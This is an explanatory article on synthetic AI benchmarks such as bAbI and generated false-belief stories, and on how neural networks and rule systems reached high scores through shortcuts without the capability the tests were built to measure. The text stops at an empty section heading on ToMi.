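# Synthetic AI benchmarks solved without the capability they were built to test

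## What a synthetic benchmark is and what a high score on it can show

A benchmark is a set of questions with agreed answers that researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks use existing material, such as photographs, newspaper text or exam papers. In a synthetic benchmark, a program generates the questions and answers from explicit rules. The program might place a few coloured shapes on a blank canvas, print the question "How many red squares are there?" and compute the answer from its record of what it placed. The designers usually want to isolate one ability, called the target capability, which in this example is counting.

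A system has solved a benchmark when it scores at or near the maximum on the published test questions. The score does not show how the system reached its answers. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and a solved benchmark can have very little of it.

### Why researchers generate their tests

Machine learning researchers have long used artificial problems. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, trace the practice back to XOR, a tiny logic problem (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1) that helped motivate early work on neural networks. They generate their own stories from a simulated world and note the practical advantages. The simulation holds the complete state of that world, so the right answer to any question can be computed. It can also produce more data on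 demand, so researchers can measure how many examples a system needs before it succeeds.

A generator also lets the designer test one skill at a time. A system can fail a school science exam because it lacks vocabulary, lacks background knowledge or makes faulty deductions, and the score alone does not show which. Weston and colleagues borrowed this approach from software engineering, where programmers test each function by itself before testing the whole program.

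Another problem was that answers in collected data could often be guessed from the question alone. In visual question answering, a system receives an image and a question about it, and gives a short answer. The standard early collection, the VQA Dataset of 2015, paired photographs from the web with questions written by paid crowdworkers. Kuhnle and Copestake (2017) point out in *Deep learning evaluation using deep linguistic processing* that people rarely ask about things that are absent from a picture, so the answer to "Do you see a ...?" is mostly yes. Similarly, "snow" is a good guess when the question is what covers the ground.

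This mattered quite a lot, judging by the figures that Kuhnle (2020) collects from other groups in *Evaluating visually grounded language capabilities using microworlds*. Zhang and colleagues found that a model with no access to the image could answer almost half of the questions, and 78 per cent of those with a yes-or-no answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues removed the question instead and still got 44.3 per cent accuracy. Models like these, which receive only part of each item, are called partial-input baselines. Their score indicates how much of the test a system can pass without the rest.

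The designer of a generator can break such regularities by controlling how often each answer goes with each kind of question, although the generator's own rules are regularities too. Kuhnle and Copestake claim that such control greatly reduces hidden correlations, but they regard success on artificial data as necessary, not sufficient, for genuine language understanding. Kuhnle warns in his thesis that the more artificial the set-up, the greater the danger that a loosely specified test measures a simpler ability than its designer had in mind.

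### Learning the test and learning the ability

Most systems tested on these benchmarks are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training changes step by step until the outputs on example questions are close to the right answers. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a running summary forward. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates that control what the summary keeps and drops. A network with attention computes a weighted mix of the other elements for each element, with weights that depend on their content, so two distant words can affect each other directly. A pretrained model is a network that its developers trained on a large, general collection of text or images before applying it to the benchmark.

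Developers train the network on a training set and score it on a test set that contains none of the same items. In an in-distribution test, which is the normal case, both sets come from the same source, either through a random split or by running one generator with one group of settings. This exposes a system that has only memorized its training items, because it will fail on new ones, but not a system that relies on a pattern common to both sets.

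*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy experiment in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned where the stars were and nothing useful about what they looked like.

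A rule of this sort is a shortcut. It gives right answers on the test without the target capability, because of a regularity in how the items were made. Geirhos and colleagues identify at least three rules that fit their training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules give the same answers on in-distribution pictures, so an in-distribution score can't show which one a network learned. Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the rule the designers intended.

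Telling the rules apart requires an out-of-distribution test, whose items differ systematically from the training items. The test items might be longer, or might combine their parts differently. Kuhnle gives an example of different combinations, in which a generator produces red shapes and squares of various colours during training but withholds red squares until the test. A system that handles the red squares shows compositional generalization, the ability to deal with new combinations of parts it has seen separately.

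### Clever Hans

The standard example of right answers without the supposed ability comes from animal psychology. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, appeared to read, spell and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes comparing trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. Shown cards with numerals, Hans tapped the right number in 98 per cent of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8 per cent of 49 trials when the questioner did not. For addition, two men each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when the men repeated them knowing the answers.

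Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 2 of the 35 trials where he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89 per cent of the 56 where he managed to see him. Questioners bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and when Hans reached the right number of taps they unintentionally jerked their heads up slightly, which was his cue to stop. Once Pfungst knew this, he could produce wrong answers at will. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14.

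The ordinary demonstrations would not have revealed any of this, because the questioners knew the answers. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a working rule for machine learning from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's advice about animals. Under this rule, researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result just as well. That seems a sensible default, but it does not settle any particular case, and Geirhos and colleagues say explicitly that neural networks may well acquire high-level abilities.

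### Three kinds of overfitting

"Overfitting" covers several problems that are worth keeping apart, because they call for different remedies.

A model overfits, in the ordinary sense, when it does well on its training items and badly on new ones from the same source. A test set kept out of training detects this, but a pretrained model may already have the test in its training text. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, reviews several studies that found benchmark items there. A synthetic benchmark can generate new items, but this only partly solves the problem. As Fodor notes, a model can also learn the form and structure of a task, and that knowledge carries over to items with new numbers.

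An architecture can overfit the form of a task. Suppose every question in a benchmark requires exactly two facts from a story. A designer who builds a network with exactly two lookup steps has supplied part of the solution by hand, and this specialized architecture may do well on every item the generator can produce. Its score then reflects the designer's knowledge of the task as well as what the network learned from examples, and testing on fresh items can't separate the two. Specialized architectures are legitimate, and sometimes the built-in assumption is a good one. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have taken the position shortcut with the stars and moons.

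A research community can overfit a fixed test set even when each group does nothing wrong. Suppose a hundred models, each with a true accuracy of 80 per cent, are scored once on the same 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the luckiest will score about 83 per cent, and people will publish and build on that one. Real models share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller. Kuhnle recommends limiting how often researchers may submit to a hidden test set, partly for this reason. Fodor cites Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When papers and citations depend on a benchmark, people choose architectures and training methods to suit it. A newly generated test set removes the advantage that came from luck, but the models will still have been designed to suit the benchmark.

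Kuhnle argues, by contrast, that overfitting is the desired result for a test of a single well-defined capability, because a model that fits a suitable test perfectly has learned the ability the test requires. This argument depends on the test being suitable. For a counting test, it holds if counting is the only way to get every item right.

### How much a pass is worth

Weston and colleagues present their tasks as prerequisites. A system that passes may still be far from full reasoning, whereas a system that fails will probably fail on some real tasks as well. So failure is supposed to be the more informative outcome. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows when that is true. Write C for "the system has the capability":

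P(C | pass) = P(pass | C) × P(C) / [P(pass | C) × P(C) + P(pass | not C) × P(not C)]

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability that a system has the capability is 0.2 before the test, and that a system with the capability passes with probability 0.95. If systems without the capability pass only 5 per cent of the time, a pass raises the probability to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or about 0.83. If shortcuts let systems without the capability pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass raises it only to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.72), or about 0.21, so the pass is almost no evidence of the capability.

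A failure on the 5 per cent test lowers the probability from 0.2 to about 0.01, and a failure on the 90 per cent test lowers it to about 0.11. Failing is therefore not always stronger evidence than passing. On the 5 per cent test, they are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, and each shifts the odds by a factor of 19. Failing becomes more informative than passing only as shortcuts make the test easier to pass without the capability.

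The pass rate among systems without the capability matters most here, and it is also the hardest quantity to know. A partial-input baseline gives a rough estimate of it. If designers spend years fitting architectures to a benchmark, a growing share of systems without the capability may pass, and the same score becomes weaker evidence of the capability than it was when the benchmark came out.

### Showing that the capability is missing

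Doubt about a high score is cheap, and suspicion is not a demonstration. Three sorts of evidence can turn one into the other.

A critic can often find a rule that scores well while ignoring information the task supposedly needs, as the VQA model without images does. Such a rule shows that a system can pass the test, or much of it, without the target capability. Whether a particular high-scoring system uses that rule is a separate question, and the rule's success is weak evidence that it does when the system scores far higher than the rule.

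A critic can also make a small change to the task that should not affect anyone with the capability, and see whether the system fails. Putting the stars and moons in new positions is one such test, and so is using a questioner who does not know the sum.

One can also inspect the mechanism. Pfungst found the head movement, then confirmed its role by making it deliberately and getting the wrong answer he had chosen. For a neural network, this means finding which inputs or internal values drive an answer, altering them, and checking that the answer changes as predicted. This evidence is the most convincing of the three and usually the hardest to get, because a network may have millions of parameters.

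Failure on a variant is much easier to produce and to dispute. The variant may contain unfamiliar words or longer inputs, or require a second skill that goes unnoticed. A person who adds three-digit numbers reliably but slips on nine-digit ones can still add. Fodor accepts that limits of memory and attention cause such errors in people, but he argues that language models fail because they have learned surface heuristics instead of the structure of the problem. His evidence comes mostly from studies of models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier. He may be right about those models, but a drop in the score is compatible with both explanations. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the variant is awkward enough that even capable systems fail it half the time, while systems without the capability fail it 95 per cent of the time. A failure then lowers the probability of the capability from 0.2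 to about 0.12, whereas the 5 per cent test lowered it to 0.01.

According to Geirhos and colleagues, a good out-of-distribution test should have a clear shift in the data and a well-defined intended solution, and most current models should struggle with it. The last condition saves effort, since tests that every model passes are uninteresting. But if researchers keep only the variants that models fail, the selection effect makes a single published failure weaker evidence than it looks.

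Pfungst faced the same objection, since anyone could say that the horse was tired or confused by strange conditions. He therefore alternated, within the same series, trials in which the questioner knew the answer and trials in which the questioner did not. Hans wore blinders both in trials where he caught sight of the questioner and in trials where he did not, so the discomfort of wearing them could not explain why he failed only in the latter. A variant of a synthetic benchmark needs a similar control, a second change that is equally unfamiliar but leaves the suspected shortcut intact. If the system handles that change but fails on the other, unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the failure.

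## bAbI: short generated stories with questions

bAbI is a set of 20 question-answering tasks that Weston and colleagues, then at Facebook AI Research, released in 2015. Each item is a short story in simple English with one or more questions, and each answer is a single word or a short list of words. bAbI became a standard test for neural networks with a built-in memory, and by the end of 2016 one of these networks had passed every task. Other researchers then hid parts of the items, recombined the tasks and replaced the learned reasoning with hand-written logic, so there is a good deal of evidence about what lay behind the scores.

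### The simulator and the tasks

The stories come from a simulation that works like an old text adventure game. It contains people, objects and places, and it records where everything is, who is carrying what and whether anyone is hungry. People can go somewhere, pick things up, put them down or give them away. Rules keep the world coherent, so nobody can pick up an object that someone else is holding. A run produces commands such as "joe go playground" and "joe get football". A simple grammar turns each command into a sentence and varies the wording, so "get" may become "picked up", "got" or "grabbed". The vocabulary is about 150 words, and a task typically uses 4 people, 6 places and 3 objects.

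The tasks differ in the actions, sentence forms and questions that the generator may use. For instance, task 1 has only movements, and task 2 adds picking up and dropping objects. The table gives a typical question for each task, shortened in places. It also gives the accuracy, in per cent, that Weston and colleagues reported for an LSTM and for an extended version of their memory network.

| Task | Typical question | LSTM | Extended memory network |
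|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single supporting fact | Where is Mary? | 50 | 100 |
| 2. Two supporting facts | Where is the football? | 20 | 100 |
| 3. Three supporting facts | Where was the apple before the kitchen? | 20 | 100 |
| 4. Two-argument relations | What is the bedroom north of? | 61 | 100 |
| 5. Three-argument relations | Who gave the cake to Fred? | 70 | 98 |
| 6. Yes/no questions | Is John in the playground? | 48 | 100 |
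| 7. Counting | How many objects is Daniel holding? | 49 | 85 |
| 8. Lists and sets | What is Daniel holding? | 45 | 91 |
| 9. Simple negation | Fred is no longer in the office. Is he there? | 64 | 100 |
| 10. Indefinite knowledge | John is in one of two rooms. Is he in this one? | 44 | 98 |
| 11. Basic coreference | "Then he went to the studio." Where is Daniel? | 72 | 100 |
| 12. Conjunction | Mary and Jeff went to the kitchen. Where is Mary? | 74 | 100 |
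| 13. Compound coreference | "Then they went to the garden." Where is Daniel? | 94 | 100 |
| 14. Time reasoning | Where was Julie before the park? | 27 | 99 |
| 15. Basic deduction | Sheep fear wolves. What does this sheep fear? | 21 | 100 |
| 16. Basic induction | One swan is white. What colour is the other? | 23 | 100 |
| 17. Positional reasoning | Is the red square to the left of the triangle? | 51 | 65 |
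| 18. Size reasoning | Will the box fit in the suitcase? | 52 | 95 |
| 19. Path finding | How do you go from the den to the kitchen? | 8 | 36 |
| 20. Agents' motivations | Why did John go to the kitchen? | 91 | 100 |

A system passes a task if it reaches 95 per cent accuracy after training on 1,000 questions, though Weston and colleagues call both numbers arbitrary. They treat the tasks only as prerequisites for full reasoning. They also say the tasks complement real data and cannot replace it, so a method that does well on them should also be shown to be useful on real text.

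The bAbI tasks were also meant for systems that learn, so writing a program by hand for each task would defeat the purpose. One released version has its English words shuffled so that people can't read it, and a good learner should do about as well on it as on the original. "Towards AI-Complete Question Answering" also predicts that the tasks will change over time, as researchers design new ones to break models that passed the old ones.

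### Task 1 by hand

According to *Deconstructing bAbI Task 1*, an online analysis, every statement in the simplest task fits one of five templates: somebody went to, went back to, moved to, travelled to or journeyed to a place. With four people and six places, there are 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 possible sentences. Since the five templates all mean the same thing, these sentences describe only 24 different events. The vocabulary is 19 words, including those used in the questions.

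In the sample story, Daniel goes back to the hallway, other people move around, and the answer to "Where is Daniel?" is the hallway. When he later travels to the office, the answer changes to the office. Every question in the story can be answered by finding the last sentence that names the person and giving the place it mentions.

This rule is a legitimate way to solve task 1. People in its stories move only when a sentence reports it, so the last mention of a person settles where they are, and a careful human reader would use the rule too. But it covers very little of what following a story involves, and it fails in other bAbI tasks. "Fred is no longer in the office" names Fred and a place where he is not, and "Then he went to the studio" reports Daniel's move without naming him. A perfect score on task 1 requires only a rule that a programmer could write in a few lines. *Using NLU in Context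 for Question Answering* (2017) describes a system that uses hand-defined language patterns and no training, and claims 100 per cent on the nine tasks attempted, apart from official answers that it disputes.

### Finding facts in hops

Task 2 takes two sentences to answer. Suppose a story reports that John is in the playground, that John picked up the football and that Bob went to the kitchen, and the question is where the football is. A memory network, the kind of system that Weston and colleagues favoured, stores each sentence separately and measures how well two pieces of text match:

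s(x, y) = [U Φ_x(x)] · [U Φ_y(y)]

Here Φ_x(x) and Φ_y(y) record which words each text contains, and U is a table of numbers learned in training. Each word has a list of numbers in U. The network adds up the lists for the words in each text, multiplies the two sums entry by entry, and adds the products to get a single score. It then proceeds as follows.

1. It scores every stored sentence against the question and picks the best match. After training, this should be "John picked up the football", which shares the word "football" with the question.
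2. It scores every stored sentence again, this time against the question and the chosen sentence together. John's name now counts, so the best match should be "John is in the playground".
3. It scores every word in the vocabulary against the question and both chosen sentences, and gives the best one, "playground", as the answer.

Each search through the stored sentences is called a hop. Because adding up words discards the order of the sentences, the network also receives features that indicate which of two sentences is older. Without these features, it could not distinguish John's latest location from an earlier one. During training, the network receives the right answers and the right sentences for each hop, which the simulator marks as supporting facts.

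The original network always made two hops, and it scored 20 per cent on task 3, which needs three facts. Weston and colleagues raised the score to 100 per cent by letting the network continue until it selected a special stop entry. The network still could not distinguish "What is north of the bedroom?" from "What is the bedroom north of?", because the two questions contain the same words. Adding short word sequences to the representation raised the score on task 4 from 69 to 100 per cent. A more flexible matching function raised the score on yes/no questions from 52 to 100 per cent.

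As the designers had hoped, each failure on the tasks pointed to a specific weakness. But each fix also fitted the architecture more closely to the form of a task, so the winning system was built with some knowledge of the test before anyone else had tried it.

### From 49 per cent to nearly 100

The LSTM averaged 49 per cent in 2015 and passed none of the tasks. The extended memory network averaged 93 per cent and failed four tasks (counting, lists, positional reasoning and path finding), but it needed the supporting facts to be marked, which they seldom are in real text. Most later systems learned from the answers alone, and most trained on 10,000 questions per task instead of 1,000.

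| System | Mean error with 1,000 examples (tasks failed) | Mean error with 10,000 examples (tasks failed) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 51% (20) | |
| Extended memory network, facts marked | 7% (4) | |
| End-to-end memory network | 13.9% (11) | 4.2% (3) |
| Entity Network | 29.6% (15) | 0.5% (0) |
| Query-Reduction Network | 9.9% (7) | 0.3% (0) |
| Universal Transformer, variable steps | 4.6% (3) | 0.2% (0) |
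| STM | | 0.4% (0) |

The end-to-end memory network uses a weighted mix of the stored sentences at each hop instead of choosing one, so it can learn without marked facts. The figures for it and for the Entity Network come from *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016), where the Entity Network became the first system to pass all 20 tasks. The results for Query-Reduction Networks and STM, a later network with two interacting memories, come from *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023).

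An Entity Network keeps a fixed number of memory slots, 20 for bAbI, and updates them as it reads instead of storing the story. Each slot has a key, which can come to stand for a person or an object, and a content that changes. A gate opens when a new sentence matches the slot's key or its content. After "Mary picked up the ball", the ball's slot can hold the information that Mary has it. If the next sentence is "Mary went to the garden", the match with Mary can open the ball's slot, and the network can record the ball's new place even though the sentence does not mention the ball. Henaff and colleagues examined a version trained on task 2 whose keys they had tied to particular words. At the end of a sample story, the slots for all four people and both objects held the right places, including those not needed to answer the question. This is evidence of tracking, though it comes from one published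 story and a simplified version of the network.

There is similar evidence for the Universal Transformer. An ordinary Transformer has a fixed stack of attention layers, while the universal version applies one layer repeatedly and learns when to stop at each position. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues found in *Universal Transformers* (2018) that the model's attention gradually settled on the supporting facts. It averaged 2.3 steps per position on tasks with one supporting fact, 3.1 on tasks with two and 3.8 on tasks with three. The ordinary Transformer failed 10 of the 20 tasks even with 10,000 examples.

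The claim that bAbI was solved needs two qualifications. Henaff and colleagues trained each network ten times and reported the run that did best on separate validation questions, as did Dehghani and colleagues. Also, no system in the table passes all 20 tasks in the original setting of 1,000 examples, which Henaff and colleagues said remained an open problem. Training on 10,000 questions about the same few people and places leaves a system much less to generalize. The Query-Reduction Network scores 99.9 per cent on path finding with 10,000 questions, but 21.3 per cent with 1,000.

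Weston and colleagues thought the path-finding task would require a general search procedure, because their network failed it even with 10,000 examples. The Entity Network has no such procedure, and its slots do not interact directly, yet its error on the task was 2.3 per cent. Either the task never required search, or the network found some other regularity in the generated maps, and the score is consistent with both.

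### Answering without the question

Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran partial-input baselines on bAbI in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*. They used the same architecture throughout, a three-hop key-value memory network related to the systems above. For the passage-only version, they kept each story with its correct answer but attached a random question, which made the question useless. For the question-only version, they randomized the story instead.

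The passage-only network scored at least 50 per cent, after rounding, on 14 of the 20 tasks. It got 86 per cent on task 2, 85 on counting, 94 on compound coreference and 100 on agents' motivations. The question-only network reached 91 per cent on size reasoning, against 93 for the full network. Each task was supposed to isolate a reasoning skill, so these scores reflect poorly on the benchmark. They show that the generator's rules left strong regularities between stories and answers. Kaushik and Lipton did not investigate what those regularities were.

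Still, how good a score of 50 per cent is depends on the task. Guessing gets roughly that on yes/no questions, so the passage-only network's 53 per cent on size reasoning is unremarkable. On task 1, where the answer is one of six places, guessing gets about 17 per cent, so 53 per cent is well above chance. Some of the comparisons are also less informative because the full network performed poorly. On task 3, the passage-only network beat the full one by 60 per cent to 39, but the Entity Network got about 96 per cent, so the full network's failure cannot explain most of the gap between random guessing and a passing score.

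On several tasks, the partial versions did much worse than the full network. On task 5 (who gave what to whom), the full network scored 99 per cent and neither partial version scored above 34. The better partial version trailed the full network by 51 points on indefinite knowledge, 50 on yes/no questions, 47 on task 1, 46 on time reasoning and 41 on two-argument relations. By the 95 per cent standard, the partial versions passed only task 20. The study therefore shows that much of bAbI is easier than it looks, but ignoring the question cannot explain how the Entity Network or STM passed nearly all the other tasks.

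### Recombining the tasks

In *Dyna-bAbI*, Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2022) built the harder tasks that the original plan had called for, partly because bAbI scores barely correlated with scores on real text. They rewrote the generator so that users can set the events, sentence forms, question types and story length in a configuration file. The original code has a fixed script for each task, and many of these features never appear together. For example, pronouns occur only in stories about movement. Giving occurs in tasks 5 and 7, but neither asks where the giver or the receiver is.

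In the new tests, a model trains on the original tasks, which include every event, sentence form and question type at least once. It is then tested on stories that combine these in new ways, such as one where a character picks up an object and is called "he" in the next sentence. In a small version with only tasks 2 and 11, two networks designed for bAbI did badly: STM scored 67.6 per cent and the Entity Network 72.0. Other models could combine the two skills. BiDAF, a general question-answering network without pretraining, scored 97.2 per cent, and the pretrained language models RoBERTa and T5 scored 98 or more.

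All scores were much lower on the version with seven tasks (1, 2, 3, 5, 11, 12 and 13). The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| System | Original test, seven tasks | Recombined test |
|---|---|---|
| Entity Network | 96.8 | 22.2 |
| STM | 99.4 | 26.7 |
| BiDAF | 99.98 | 30.5 |
| RoBERTa | 99.98 | 57.7 |
| T5 | 99.8 | 49.6 |

This drop has several possible causes. The recombined stories are longer, averaging 20 sentences against 13.5 in the training data, and their questions need an average of 2.5 supporting facts instead of 1.7. In the error analysis by Tamari and colleagues, T5 scored 71.8 per cent on questions with two supporting facts and no giving, but only 5.1 per cent (5 of 99) on questions with two supporting facts that included giving. The number of facts cannot account for that difference, because it is the same in both groups.

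These questions usually require the inference that if Jeff hands Daniel the milk, the two are in the same place. Any adult reader knows this, but a network trained only on bAbI has no way to learn it, because no training question depends on it. It seems wrong to call that a failure of reasoning. T5 failed too, despite its training on a great deal of ordinary text. It also did poorly on the other questions. Without the 567 that involve giving, its score would still be only about 58 per cent.

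### How much was the training set's fault

Tamari and colleagues then changed the training data, testing only T5. In one experiment they kept the original stories and added questions about where people and objects were. This tripled the number of questions to about 190,000, and T5's accuracy on the recombined seven-task test rose from 49.6 to 71.6 per cent. They describe the gain as marginal, which fits the smaller rise on the twelve-task version, from 67.4 to 72.2 per cent, better than it fits this one.

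The other attempt used only 17,000 questions but drew them from more varied stories. The generator discarded easy items until questions with different numbers of supporting facts were about equally common. The new stories also included location questions after someone had given something away. Pronouns and joint subjects still appeared only in sentences about movement, so their combinations with other events were still new at test time. T5 scored 95.8 per cent overall and 93.8 per cent on questions with three or more supporting facts.

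With less than a third as much training data, T5 recovered nearly all of the performance it had lost, which is strong evidence that much of the fault lay in the original training set. A narrow rule was enough to get full marks on bAbI's original stories, so training on them did little to make T5 learn a general one. The study didn't retrain the Entity Network or STM, so whether they would have recovered in the same way is unknown.

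Even with varied training, T5 reached only 84.8 per cent on the twelve-task version, which adds yes/no questions, counting, lists, negation and indefinite statements. Tamari and colleagues took 446 yes/no questions whose answer was yes and asked each in two forms, roughly "Is Bill in the office?" and "Where is Bill?". T5 got 354 right in the "where" form and only 213 in the yes/no form. In 145 cases it named the right place but failed to confirm that the person was there. A reader who had worked out where everybody was would be unlikely to make this mistake.

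T5 probably used a shortcut on another group of questions. In one story, John is in the bedroom or the kitchen, and Daniel is in the school or the bedroom. John drops a football and Daniel picks it up, so both must be in the bedroom. T5 always answered "maybe" to questions of this type, which was a typical answer in the training data when a sentence had put the person in one of two places.

More examples would probably have fixed some of this, because T5 could learn the patterns once it had seen examples of them. When Tamari and colleagues trained it on the original tasks and then on just 500 new-style questions of each type, it exceeded 90 per cent on both the seven-task and the twelve-task tests.

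StepGame, which Shi and colleagues published in 2022, consists of generated stories about the relative positions of objects. They built it partly because bAbI uses the same few names and relations in training and testing. Models can train on StepGame's own examples, which avoids the complaint that the test material is unfamiliar. In the figures that Yang and colleagues collect, STM scored 53.4 per cent on one-step questions and 15.1 per cent on five-step ones, while the Universal Transformer fell from 45.1 to 13.5 per cent. Guessing among the nine relations would score about 11 per cent. Both models had passed bAbI's positional reasoning task, so they had not learned a general method for spatial reasoning from it. StepGame also adds distracting statements, which may account for part of the difficulty.

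### Language models and logic solvers

Large language models can attempt bAbI without any training on it, using a few worked examples in the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested a late version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, this way. It averaged 80.3 per cent, and 86.2 per cent when the examples stated the relevant facts before the answer. It did well on single facts and simple negation but reached only 54.1 per cent on task 3 and 28.7 per cent on path finding, even when the examples stated the facts. GPT-3 is several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence about the models of 2026. A high score from a newer model would also be hard to interpret, because bAbI's questions, answers and source code have been on the web since 2015 and may be in the model's training text.

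Yang and colleagues then used GPT-3 only to translate each sentence into a formal statement, such as go(Max, bathroom). A logic solver worked out the answer from those statements and a set of general rules, including the rule that a fact continues to hold until some event changes it. The combination scored 99.99 per cent. It disagreed with the official answers on two questions, both of which turned out to be ambiguous.

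People had written the rules, so the result is not evidence that GPT-3 could reason through the stories. But GPT-3 could translate bAbI's sentences almost perfectly, so its errors when it worked alone came mostly from combining them. The result also confirms that correct translation plus a modest set of hand-written rules is enough for all 20 bAbI tasks, as task 1 had suggested.

Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, tried to remove the hand-written part. In their system, Meta's Llama 3.3 translates the sentences, and a separate program searches for logical rules that reproduce the answers in the training set. Without help, the system scored 100 per cent on 15 tasks, including path finding. It could not solve tasks 2, 3 and 5 because there were too many candidate rules to search. Memory networks had passed those three a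 decade earlier with marked facts, so which bAbI tasks are easy depends heavily on the method.

Two more tasks needed human help. For counting, Borroto and colleagues supplied a definition of the number of items a person carries. Positional reasoning called for a recursive rule, under which A is above B if A is above some C that is above B. Searching for such rules took too much computation, so they reformulated the problem to allow rules without recursion. The learned rules scored 97.8 per cent, above bAbI's pass mark, though Borroto and colleagues acknowledge that they do not generalize as the intended rules would. Because the learned rules can be read, one can see that the system passed the task without the general rule it was meant to require, whereas with a neural network one could only suspect this.

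Researchers still build on the stories. *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2025) adapts them into long passages in several languages, and other researchers have turned the format into tests about false beliefs. *Voltic* (2026) tests its proposed memory design partly on the one-, two- and three-fact tasks in BABILong, a version that embeds the facts in unrelated text.

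## Generated false-belief stories as a test of theory of mind

bAbI's questions are about where people and things are, not about what anyone in the story believes. Theory of mind is the psychologists' term for the ability to reason about what other people believe, want or know. The standard test of it depends on a character who is mistaken, and in 2017 researchers began to generate stories of this kind in the bAbI format.

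### From the Sally-Anne test to ToM-bAbI

In the Sally-Anne test, which Baron-Cohen and colleagues published in 1985, a child watches Sally put a marble in her basket and leave the room. Anne moves the marble to her own box, Sally comes back, and the child is asked where Sally will look for it. Most three-year-olds say the box, where the marble is, while most older children say the basket, because Sally did not see the move. The child also answers two control questions, about where the marble really is and where it was at first, since a child who had lost track of the marble could name the basket by luck.

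Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief, and Anne's belief about what Sally believes is a second-order belief. Children usually can't answer questions about second-order beliefs correctly until they are six or seven.

In *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?*, Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths (2017) generated the first bAbI-style false-belief stories and tested an end-to-end memory network on them. In one experiment, they trained the network on stories that stated Sally's belief outright, each with a question about where she searched. The network then passed the false-belief test but failed the true-belief version, in which Sally sees the milk being moved. It seemed to have learned to find the sentence that mentions both Sally and a container. In a false-belief story, that is the sentence in which she puts the milk away, so this rule gives the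 right answer.

*Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) later introduced a larger collection. It has three types of story (true belief, false belief and second-order false belief) and four types of question (memory, reality, first-order and second-order). One set, ToM-easy, has a single episode per story, while the other, ToM, combines several. The two sets became known as ToM-bAbI.

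Nematzadeh and colleagues tested four networks, each of which had done well on bAbI or extended a network that had. All four scored 100 per cent on ToM-easy and between 82 and 94 per cent on ToM. The pass mark was 95 per cent, so they concluded that all four had failed ToM. They also concluded that such networks cannot keep track of inconsistent states of the world.

### Full marks without the characters

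Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, noticed that each type of story followed a fixed sequence of events. They wrote a short set of rules that answers every question in both sets correctly. Here is a second-order false-belief story built on the same template:

1. Anne entered the garden.
2. Sally entered the garden.
3. The hat is in the basket.
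4. Sally exited the garden.
5. Anne moved the hat to the box.
6. Anne exited the garden.
7. Sally entered the garden.

The generator treats all containers as transparent, so Sally sees the hat in the box when she returns. Anne has left by then, so she does not know that Sally knows where the hat is. A keyword in the question ("beginning", "really", "look" or "think") determines which rule applies.

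| Question | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where was the hat at the beginning? | Place in the first mention of the hat | Basket |
| Where is the hat really? | Place in the last mention of the hat | Box |
| Where will Sally look for the hat? | Place in the last mention before the last "exited" | Box |
| Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the hat? | Place in the last mention before the first "exited" | Basket |

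All four answers are right. Without sentences 6 and 7, this would be an ordinary false-belief story with only one "exited", and both belief rules would correctly give the basket. In a true-belief story nobody leaves, so the rules default to the last place mentioned.

The rules don't refer to any person, so replacing both names with "somebody" would give the same four answers. They work because every generated question is about the same role in the template. If the question were where Anne would look in the ordinary false-belief story, the rules would give the basket, although Anne has just put the hat in the box herself.

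These rules are stronger evidence against the benchmark than a lower score on a new test would be, because defenders can blame a drop on unfamiliar material. Anyone can check that the rules contain no information about people, so they prove that a system with no theory of mind can get full marks on ToM-bAbI. Whether any particular network used them remains unproven, and Le and colleagues say only that the networks can learn such simple rules. *Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models*, by Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues, comes closer to showing what a network does. It analyses a memory network's attention and equates success on the questions with recognizing which type of story the network has been given.

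The networks' failures on ToM were also misleading. When Le and colleagues trained a memory network on it, the network scored 98.6 per cent on first-order questions and 95.3 on second-order ones, but only 71.9 on memory questions, because the stories were often too long for its memory and the sentence giving the object's first location had dropped out. Nematzadeh and colleagues had reported 17.3 per cent for the same kind of network on first-order questions in false-belief stories. Le and colleagues could not explain the difference but suspected that they had tuned the network more thoroughly. Either way, the test's first users had taken a low score as evidence of how the network handled beliefs, when much of it depended on memory size and tuning.

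### ToMi and joint accuracy

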